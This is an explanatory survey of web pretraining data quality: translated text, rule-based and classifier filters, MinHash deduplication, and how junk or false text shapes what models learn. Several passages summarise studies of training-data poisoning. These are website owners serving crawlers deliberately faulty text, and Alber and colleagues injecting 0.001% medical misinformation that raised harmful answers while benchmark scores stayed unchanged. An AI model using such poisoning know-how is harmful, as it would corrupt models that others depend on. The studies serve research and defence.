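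Some researchers translate English text on purpose to train models in other languages. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a method that splits high-quality English web documents into sentences, translates each sentence separately and joins the results. The resulting dataset covers ten languages. The idea is that the important patterns of language and meaning survive imperfect translation, so the text could help a model begin to learn languages that have little text of their own.

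In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of translated text. They took ordinary English web text from mC4 and much better English text from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. They also used machine translations of both into French, to vary language and quality separately. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on different combinations of these texts.

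The model trained entirely on the French translation of the educational pages did best on French tests. A model trained on half of the educational text in English and half in French scored within 1% of it. Models trained only on the ordinary text did much worse, whether that text was in English, French or both. The educational pages evidently kept their advantage after machine translation.

However, this experiment compared good translated text with ordinary translated text, not with good French by French writers. The tests were also French versions of English ones, mostly multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. A model could do well on them while writing stilted French and knowing little about France.

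A second experiment, in Chinese, partly addressed this. Seto and colleagues used CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart to MMLU, to compare translated English educational pages with a Chinese collection that its builders had selected in the same way. The model trained on the translated pages did worse, even when compared with a model trained on half of the Chinese collection in English translation. Even good English pages leave out much of what a Chinese exam covers, so a perfect translation of them would leave it out too.

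### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the two bodies of evidence probably comes from the quality of the source text, which made a large difference in the French experiment. Seto and colleagues translated pages that a classifier had already chosen as educational, while the text that Thompson and colleagues found had started as tips for boat owners.

Translator quality probably matters too, but the French and Chinese experiments did not vary it, and software translates both languages well. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, reports that quality clearly changes at around a million parallel documents (documents that exist in two languages). The languages that most need translated training text mostly have fewer than that, and so have the worst translators. Much of the machine translation already on the web also came from older systems,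 and those pages stay the same when translators improve.

A model can still perform well when trained on a fair amount of weaker text if it also has enough good text. In Seto and colleagues' experiment, models trained on half ordinary and half educational English ended up within 1% of those trained on educational English alone. After a shorter training run, the gap was 2% to 2.5%. A small language may not have enough good text to make up half of the training data.

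Money and institutions can partly make up for a language's small web presence. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, found that they preserve meaning better when translating languages that are well represented in pretraining data. But Maltese did better than its web presence would suggest, probably because it is an official EU language with carefully made parallel texts and steady institutional support.

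### Do filters remove bad translations?

Until recently, most quality classifiers worked only in English. Since 2025, researchers have extended them to other languages, and models trained on the filtered text usually score higher. None of the three studies below tested whether their classifiers remove bad translations.

Seto and colleagues trained a classifier on English examples only, using software that represents sentences from different languages in the same numerical form. Training on the French, German and Chinese pages it selected improved models in those languages by 2% to 4%. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on good examples pooled from many languages. It raised average scores by about two percentage points in both Chinese and Spanish, compared with no classifier.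 A version trained only on Nordic languages was slightly better at choosing French pages than one trained on French.

The researchers can't tell whether these classifiers detect good content or just the formatting that their good examples share. Those examples include GPT-4 conversations and other synthetic text, so the classifier is unlikely to reject a page because a machine wrote it. Turki and colleagues came closer to the problem by training the classifier to reject fluent text of little use instead of random web pages, which improved results in French and Spanish. Their version might reject a well-translated content-farm article, though not a bad translation of a good one.

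The widest-ranging attempt at filtering may be particularly likely to miss bad translations. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, had a language model translate about five million pages from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with existing English classifiers, then trained a small network to predict each score from the original page. Training on the filtered text raised the average score of 1-billion-parameter models from 38.5% to as much as 41.4%. The gain was about half a point for an 8-billion-parameter model that got the filtered text only in the last stage of training.

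If software has turned a decent English article into clumsy Basque, translating it back into English may repair much of the damage, so the page may score nearly as high as the original article. Sabolčec and colleagues told their translator to preserve errors, but they did not check how errors from machine translation affected the scores. For some of the smaller languages, they tested whether the classifier preferred encyclopedia-style text written by a language model to ordinary web pages. For languages beyond the top 100, they compared the classifier's scores with those of other language models, not with the judgement of people who speak the languages.

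Filters that check the language of a page don't remove bad translations either, since a bad Basque translation is still in Basque. They can also discard much of the correct text in a small language. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied one to a noisy Lingala collection, the share of correct text rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter also removed half of the correct sentences.

Thompson and colleagues suggest removing sentences that exist in many languages. This would target mass translation directly, whatever the quality of the original article. It could also remove some of the best text a small language has, because people translate some works into many languages by hand. Religious sentences make up 3.4% of the English in sets of translations covering two languages and 5.4% in sets covering eight or more, and some of them are presumably scripture. According to *Omnilingual MT*, the languages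 at the bottom of its scale have less parallel text than a typical Bible translation would provide.

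## How do filters decide what to keep, and what gets past them?

A single Common Crawl release holds about two billion pages, so dataset builders start with checks that need very little computation per page and run the more demanding ones only on the pages that remain. They usually apply rules about a page's form, then remove near-copies, then score the remaining pages with a model, but none of these steps checks whether what a page says is true.

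### Rules about form

The first filters use simple counts and text matches. C4, the English dataset with the machine-translated patents, leaves out every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes most menus and buttons. It also leaves out pages with fewer than three sentences, pages with any word from a list of obscenities, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means stray computer code. The bracket rule would also remove spinning templates that spammers published by mistake.

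DeepMind wrote another widely copied set of rules for Gopher, a language model from 2021. The rules check that a page has a reasonable number of words, that common words such as "the" and "of" appear, that most words contain a letter, and that lines and phrases don't repeat too often. Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens, combines rules from C4 and Gopher and adds a filter for toxic language.

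A simple rule can remove a lot of text. Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules on the crawl that C4 came from. The punctuation rule improved their test model more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. Together, the other rules improved the model more than the punctuation rule did and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb uses them without the punctuation rule.

Rules like these work well on pages that are barely prose, such as lists of links or product codes, but keyword nonsense often has the form of prose. The OneNote page from the first section has long paragraphs of mostly ordinary words and repeats its main search phrase only occasionally, which is presumably why it passed the rules on length and repetition. Bad lines can also survive inside passable pages. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to label individual lines of FineWeb and find the bad ones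 that FineWeb's rules had missed.

### Near-copies

To remove near-copies, a program needs a measure of how alike two pages are. FineWeb's builders split each page into overlapping five-word sequences and define the similarity of two pages as

s = (number of sequences in both pages) / (number of sequences in either page).

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so filters use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the program records only the smallest number for each page. Across any two pages, each distinct sequence is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two pages have the same smallest number only if it comes from a sequence they share, and the probability of this is s, the fraction of their distinct sequences that appear on both pages.

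FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. A given group matches with probability s⁸, so the probability of catching the pair is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Suppose somebody copies an article and changes a random 2% of its words. The probability that a five-word sequence survives with none of its words changed is 0.98⁵, or 0.904. The two versions have equally many sequences, so s = 0.904 / (2 − 0.904) = 0.82, and the formula gives a 97% chance of catching the copy. That chance falls quickly as more words change.

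| Words changed | Similarity (s) | Chance of catching the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.82 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.003% |

Deduplication therefore removes reposted press releases and mirrored sites but little spun text. Two articles spun from one template with three options at every fourth word, as The Best Spinner's manual recommended, typically have a similarity of about 0.16. A thousand such articles form half a million pairs, and the filter would catch a handful of them. Hugging Face acknowledges that this type of deduplication compares only surface wording and that recognizing synonyms and paraphrases is a separate problem.

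Removing more duplicates can make a dataset worse. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all their crawls together, from newest to oldest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. They then trained one model on what was left of a 2013 crawl and another on the text removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

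The likely reason is that good pages often stay online for years, so a later crawl already contained them and the 2013 copies were removed as duplicates. Much of the junk was unique, so it was kept. FineWeb's builders therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page captured in many crawls can appear many times in the dataset.

The failed attempt left them with a better and a worse version of the same crawl, so they measured more than fifty properties of each and looked for those that differed most. This led to three new rules, which drop a page if too few of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines make up too much of it, or if most of its lines are very short. Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl.

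Whole-page comparison also misses passages that recur in otherwise different pages. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) started from FineWeb and deleted word-for-word repeats of more than 50 tokens, keeping only the first occurrence of each. This removes boilerplate and pasted paragraphs, but spun text contains few repeated runs that long.

### Perplexity against Wikipedia

A perplexity filter measures how well a model trained on trusted text predicts a page. CCNet, the software behind the multilingual dataset CC-100, uses a small model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the four before it. CC-100's builders kept only pages with low perplexity, meaning those the model predicted well.

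This method can catch some of the spun text that deduplication misses. When a spinner replaces "alternative" with "different", the Wikipedia model gives the new word a low probability. If one word in five changes, and each replacement is 50 times less likely than the original word, the page's perplexity rises by a factor of 50^0.2, or about 2.2, which may or may not be enough to exclude it. A spun encyclopedia article could still score better than a genuine conversation, because its style is closer to Wikipedia's.

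Fluent LLM-written text should pass perplexity filters easily, because these filters keep text with low perplexity. Detectors such as Binoculars start from low perplexity as a sign that text is machine-generated.

Perplexity filters were also less useful than classifiers. In *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), filtering by perplexity raised a small model's average benchmark score from 27.5 to 29.0, while a simple classifier raised it to 30.2.

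### How two quality classifiers work

That classifier runs on fastText, a program fast enough to score a whole crawl on ordinary processors. FastText learns a list of numbers for each word, and in some versions for short runs of words. To score a page, it averages the lists for all the words on the page and converts the average into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *v* + *b*)).

*v* is the page's average, and *w* and *b* are weights that the program learns from examples. Because fastText averages, it mostly measures which words a page uses and how often, and is little affected by the order of sentences or whether one follows logically from another.

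Li and colleagues trained their filter on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from popular answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team used the filter to score every page that had passed their rules and deduplication, and kept the top 10%. The resulting dataset is called DCLM.

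Both sources consist of questions and answers, a format that many good pages don't use. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) argues that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles as low quality, because they appear among the ordinary web pages but not among the good examples.

To train FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The model added points as a page met successive criteria. They instructed it to focus on material for primary and middle school so that it would not simply favour research papers.

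Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. An existing program converts each page's text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the new model predicts Llama's rating from that list. They rounded the predictions and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Even with the small model, the scoring took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

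The small model reproduced Llama's decisions fairly well, with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of the model's selections that Llama also selected with the share of Llama's selections that the model also selected, so it measures only agreement with Llama. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) compared a later version of Llama with students, three of whom rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, a big difference when the cut-off is 3 out of 5. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

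### What a high score means

People often describe classifiers like DCLM's as finding pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier that trained on equal numbers of good examples and web pages would give a page the score

*g* / (*g* + *w*),

where *g* is how common such a page is among the good examples and *w* is how common it is on the web. Take a page with *g* = 8 and *w* = 8, in arbitrary units. Its score is 0.5. A page with *g* = 2 and *w* = 0.2 scores 0.91. The second page is four times rarer among the good examples, but it ranks higher because it is forty times rarer on the web.

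Nait Saada and colleagues tested the effect of this by training small models on increasingly narrow selections of pages. The models generally got better at ARC's easier science questions, but with most sets of good examples they eventually got worse at predicting the good examples. In two cases they became worse at it than a model trained on unfiltered text. Both results should have improved if the classifier had been selecting pages like the good examples.

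The researchers' explanation is that the classifier favours the part of the good set that looks least like the web, and that this part happens to be closest to the benchmarks. So the classifier works largely by removing typical web text. This works well when typical web text is bad, but the classifier has no particular way to catch junk that looks unlike the rest of the web.

### What gets through

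Searches of finished datasets turn up plenty of pages a person would have rejected. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine for the training data of a Swiss language model. A search of its filtered German text for a rude phrase meaning "shut up" returned some ordinary jokes and merchandise, but also pages that look machine-assembled, with the phrase repeated among stray menu labels and a mention of Amazon's cloud services. One of these pages was filed under "current world news", and another, on a different site with much of the same text, was filed under "Syria news".

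The team also searched for the claim that vaccines cause autism in part of a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages scoring 2 or more. The top results included several pages refuting the claim and one headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism". A page can evidently sound educational and still make a false claim. These examples came from searches for bad content, so they don't show how common such pages are.

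Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, came closer to measuring a rate. Some website owners who object to AI companies copying their pages now serve crawlers machine-generated text. Some of this text is meaningless and mainly wastes the crawler's time, while some reads normally but contains deliberate errors, such as a news item about a nonexistent baseball team. Because the researchers knew where the text came from, they could follow it through the process without relying on a detector.

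Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of this kind from three sites. FineWeb draws only on crawls up to June 2025, but some of those also contain pages from one of the sites. The researchers checked two of these earlier crawls, which contained 36 of the site's pages, and found one of the 36 in FineWeb. It includes a passage about something that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas." FineWeb's language filter, which checks only the language, had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

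One page in 36 is about what we would expect, since 3.0% of the site's archived pages passed when Zhang and colleagues ran them through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. But 69% of the archived pages from another site with meaningless text also passed, so a single pass rate for "generated nonsense" would be misleading.

C4's filters kept 51% of the deliberately faulty text, FineWeb's kept 13%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. DCLM's filters also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, which the faulty text resembles, so their low figure doesn't show that they spotted the errors. FineWeb's filters kept 0.3% of the genuine documentation, far less than they kept of the faulty text. The researchers found no filter that removed text because it was wrong.

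In one test, faulty code looked so similar to genuine code that filters designed for code kept 93.6% of the faulty files and 95.0% of real ones from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the faulty files they checked before filtering, and in 65.2% of those that survived. The faulty code would reach these filters only if somebody uploaded it to a public collection, because they process shared code files and not web pages. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material, so they could not say how much harm it would do.

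Large companies keep their filters mostly secret, but some traces of their data are public. OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by taking a large sample of text and repeatedly joining the pieces that most often occur together, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the sample.

In May 2024, MIT Technology Review reported on a list of GPT-4o's 100 longest Chinese tokens, compiled by Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton. Only three were phrases people would use in everyday conversation. The others came mostly from gambling and pornography spam, and the longest was an advertisement for free Japanese pornographic videos. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that more than 23% of GPT-4o's tokens with over two Chinese characters related to pornography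 or online gambling.

Spam must therefore have been very common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. The company may have filtered the model's training text more strictly, in which case GPT-4o was trained on less of this spam than its vocabulary suggests.

### Do classifiers favour LLM-written text?

In the second section's examples, filtering with a classifier could lower the LLM-written share of a crawl's tokens from 28% to 16% or raise it to 44%. Which example is more realistic depends on whether classifiers score LLM-written pages above or below human-written ones.

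There are good reasons to suspect that quality filters score machine-generated text higher than human writing. Many developers train classifiers on LLM-written examples of good text. GPT-4 wrote most of the instruction data used to train DCLM's classifier. For one of the two classifiers used for GneissWeb, Emami Gohari and colleagues chose 200,000 good examples, of which 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar texts written by the language model Mixtral. All the bad examples were web pages, so a classifier could separate most of the two groups just by recognizing Mixtral's style. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, describes a classifier whose good examples include LLM-written textbook material. Its developers then retrained it on its own selections, which could strengthen any bias it had toward LLM-written text.

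Classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's learn from a language model's ratings, so they could inherit that model's preferences. Search Engine Journal reported on a study by Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and others in which language models chose between human-written and LLM-written descriptions of the same product. When GPT-4 had written the LLM version, the models chose it 89% of the time, while human raters chose it 36% of the time. Choosing a product is a different task from rating how educational a page is, so this is only indirect evidence.

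In the most relevant experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions of each page with three educational classifiers.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
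| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages moved from a score of 2 or below to a passing score of 3. That is a large share for FineWeb-Edu, because its filter keeps less than a tenth of the text.

However, the language model that rewrote the pages also made them read like an encyclopedia, and a human editor who did the same might have raised the scores just as much. The rewriting may also have removed clutter that deserved a low score, or added information despite the instructions. The result may not apply to most LLM-written pages on the web, because a site owner who asks a chatbot for a cheerful page about roofing won't get an encyclopedia article.

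Zhang and colleagues also scored their deliberately faulty text with both classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for a sample of FineWeb. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of it above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of English pages from a raw crawl. Most of the faulty text imitates technical documentation, so its subject may explain these scores better than its being machine-generated does.

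*It's All Training* (2026) found that text developers had generated for training averaged 2.23 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, higher than five other English datasets. The test used only 100 documents from each dataset, and it is weak evidence about spam because the developers had designed their text to be informative.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found no such preference. It had language models write comments on online videos, then ran these and real viewers' comments through filters modelled on those used for pretraining data. Educational scores were low and similar for both. The human comments were among the most likely to pass the filters, along with LLM-written comments that the researchers had deliberately made varied. Comments contain little educational material whoever writes them, which may explain the similar scores.

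The evidence that filters generally prefer LLM-written text is therefore thin. These results suggest that educational classifiers give higher scores to a clear, explanatory style, which language models can produce easily, but none of the experiments compared human-written and LLM-written pages on the same subjects from a real crawl. Any preference could also change over time. Under Nait Saada and colleagues' formula, a page scores higher when pages of its kind are rare on the web. LLM-written pages were rare when Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier. If a developer retrained it using ordinary pages from a 2026 crawl, many of those pages would be LLM-written, and the classifier would be more likely to give their style a lower score.

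## What does junk text do to the facts a model learns?

Junk text can keep a model from learning true facts by crowding them out, and it can teach the model false ones. The junk that does the most damage in one way may do little in the other. A thousand reworded copies of one article probably do little to reduce what a model learns about other subjects, but if the article contains an error, each copy makes the model more likely to repeat it.

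### Counting the facts in a model

The facts in real web text are hard to count, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented people in *Physics of Language Models*. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a workplace city determined by the employer. It then put these details in sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." It had 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the training data could describe the same person a thousand times with different wording each time.

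Because the facts are random, a model can only know them by storing them. A birth city drawn from 200 equally likely ones carries log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits of information, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 carries 16. Everything about a person except the name comes to 47.6 bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, the amount it has stored about that fact is

bits stored = log₂(number of options × *p*).

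A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 in 200 has stored none, because that is no better than chance. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the people, included a similar term for names, and divided the total by the model's number of parameters.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, and about 1 bit after 100. An exposure is one appearance of the fact, in any wording. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

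### How junk crowds out facts

Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the biographies with junk. Useful biographies made up one eighth of the tokens. The rest were biographies from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most twice in the shorter runs, too seldom for a model to learn them. Training was eight times longer, so each person in the useful biographies still appeared 100 times, but the model stored 20 times less about them than without the junk.

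| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk in the training text | Useful bits stored per parameter (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | Seven eighths | 0.05 |
| 300 | Seven eighths | 0.33 |
| 600 | Seven eighths | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | Seven eighths | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | None | 2 |

Allen-Zhu and Li report that the longer runs with junk lost capacity by factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3, but they measure all of these losses against the junk-free run at 100 exposures. At 1,000 exposures, the junk-free run stored about 2.6 times as much as the run with junk. The run with junk at 1,000 exposures also stored less than the junk-free run at 100 exposures, although it took 80 times as much training.

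When the researchers drew the junk from only 1,000 people, so that the same details recurred many times, the junk caused no loss. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant, cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. With the token, the model stored as much at 300 exposures as it had at 100 without junk.

A likely explanation is that each one-off biography pushes the model's parameters toward a fact that never appears again, which weakens facts the model has only partly learned. When the biographies cover only 1,000 people, the model soon learns them all, and its parameters then change little. The token lets the model process the useful biographies separately from junk that otherwise looks just like them.

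### Spun copies and unique nonsense

These experiments suggest that spun copies displace fewer facts than the same amount of unique text. Spinning mostly changes the wording, and varied wording used almost none of the models' capacity. Models stored slightly more from biographies written in many wordings than from one fixed version repeated 1,000 times. When Llama 2 wrote 40 versions of each biography, the models stored slightly less, because the rewrites added irrelevant details that differed each time.

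Real spun text probably falls somewhere between the experiment's harmless junk and its harmful junk. It is much less repetitive than the harmless junk, which mentioned each of its 1,000 people tens of thousands of times. The clusters of spun wiki pages in the *DSpin* study averaged only about 18 pages each.

Unique junk on the web includes keyword nonsense and the serial numbers of random products, an example from Allen-Zhu and Li. Deduplication keeps this kind of junk, which by this measure is more harmful than repeated junk.

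The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in some respects. The junk biographies had exactly the same form as the useful ones, whereas a model can often distinguish keyword nonsense from an encyclopedia article within a few words, which may work much like the special token. Well-known facts also get far more than 1,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Common Crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. Junk should therefore mostly cost a model obscure facts. (Models can also lose rare content by training on earlier models' output, which a later section covers.)

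The experiment also understates the harm from junk, because the researchers lengthened training to make up for it. If a developer has a fixed number of training tokens and fills seven eighths of them with junk, each useful fact also appears only one eighth as often.

### When the other text is good

Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed similar biographies with real web text from FineWeb-Edu in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). A model with 70 million parameters learned facts about almost none of the 320,000 people until the biographies made up about 30% of the mix. At 20%, it had still learned almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person. FineWeb-Edu is one of the better web datasets, so good text can also keep a model from learning facts found elsewhere in the mix.

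Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. It has limited room, and training fills that room with whatever reduces the prediction error most. General patterns in web text help with many predictions, while a rare fact helps with only a few. By their analysis, a fact gets a place once its frequency in the training text exceeds a threshold,

threshold ∝ 1 / (model size)^(α + 1),

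where α describes how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. In their experiment the exponent came out at about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The researchers found a similar pattern for real facts in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. On real data the jump from ignorance to knowledge may be less abrupt, because facts differ in how hard they are to learn.

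Longer training helped much more in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, probably because their random junk contained nothing worth storing. The junk slowed the learning of useful facts but, unlike the patterns in real web text, did not permanently compete with them for space in the model.

Because of this threshold, a model can also learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. When the researchers removed half of the people and trained the model on the rest twice as often, its accuracy rose to 37%.

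### Labelling pages by source

Since a marker recovered much of the lost capacity, a developer might label pages instead of deleting the bad ones. Every crawled page already comes with a label, its web address, which standard training leaves out. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of each page for the first 90% of training, and trained the model to predict only the text that followed. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without it.

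With this method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored as well after training on 160 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 240 billion. The method also improved models of other sizes and models trained on C4, a dataset filtered with only simple rules. The benefit remained when the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, so it seems to come mainly from showing the model which pages share a source.

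The model also learned something about its sources. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when each question followed the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when each followed the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

It is less clear that the labels help models store facts, as the special token did. On MMLU, a test that requires a lot of knowledge, the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 across all ten tests. Gao and colleagues also trained each model only once.

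Later experiments broadly confirm the gain in efficiency. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the scores of ordinary models trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or educational quality made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough. Scores rounded to whole numbers didn't help, but scores to one decimal place raised the average on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.3%. Web addresses raised it to 47.7%, and using both was no better in the end.

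Allen-Zhu and Li's token and the rounded scores both made only crude distinctions, but the token worked and the scores didn't, probably because the token separated facts from noise. Fan and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, which excludes every page that scored below 3, so the three remaining grades only separated good pages from slightly better ones.

*MAPLE* (2026) tested location labels on news text and reports a modest but consistent benefit. It also points out that one question can have several right answers, depending on the source. For example, the answer to "Who is the president?" changes with the country and the year. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge sources, a model that has seen only bare text has to work out a claim's source mostly by style. Style is a poor way to recognize false claims, since they can be written in the same style as true ones.

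### A small dose of false medicine

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to affect a model. They added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training set. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

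Such a small dose can matter because false pages compete mainly with other pages on the same subject. If genuine pages about a treatment make up 0.01% of a training set, false articles about it amounting to 0.001% of the set would be one in eleven of the pages on that treatment. The same dose spread across all of medicine would presumably have much less effect. Alber and colleagues added the articles deliberately, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker could do than of the effect of ordinary bad health pages.

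The unchanged benchmark scores make it hard to choose a filter. A benchmark averages over many questions, few of which concern any one treatment. Dataset builders compare filters mainly by these averages, so a filter that admits false medical pages can look as good as one that removes them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, another review, concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

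As a remedy, Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers against a database of known relationships in medicine. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It leaves the model unchanged, so it protects only users whose software includes the check.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A model can learn an error that nobody planted. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who goes by the name Paralabrax clathratus drew attention to the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a scientific paper. No such technique exists. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and scanning software that read straight across the page would have joined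 them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the same fault in the scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. There it probably arose separately, as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

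The researchers gave several models passages from the old papers to continue, to see which had picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3 consistently wrote it. The earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. The researchers concluded from what is known about these models' training data that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but they may have just memorized the faulty scans, which few other pages would have contradicted. A model that completes a passage from 1959 with the phrase might never recommend the technique to a chemist. It is also hard to know how much models helped spread the phrase, which had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. The Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3, and people accepted the phrase too. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, at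 first defended its use in a paper about bacterial cellulose as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction.

### Why agreement matters more than truth

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Suppose that a share *f* of pages complete a sentence with one answer and the rest complete it with another. If the model gives the first answer a probability of *p*, its average loss at that point is

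−*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = *f*. If 60% of the pages are wrong in the same way, the best prediction gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%. A model that always writes its likeliest answer would then be wrong every time.

Errors do less harm when they differ from one another. If 40% of pages contain the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 10%, and the right answer is the most likely one.

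Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models lean toward the truth beyond this effect. He trained them on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to it and to every wrong solution his error-making program could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%.

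When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the truth a 59% share. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was about 49%, so the model did not favour the truth. The false rule also made the models' written answers much worse, with 36% of test problems solved, compared with 53% for models trained with random errors.

The models then favored whichever solution was more common. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% used it, they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had much less effect, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

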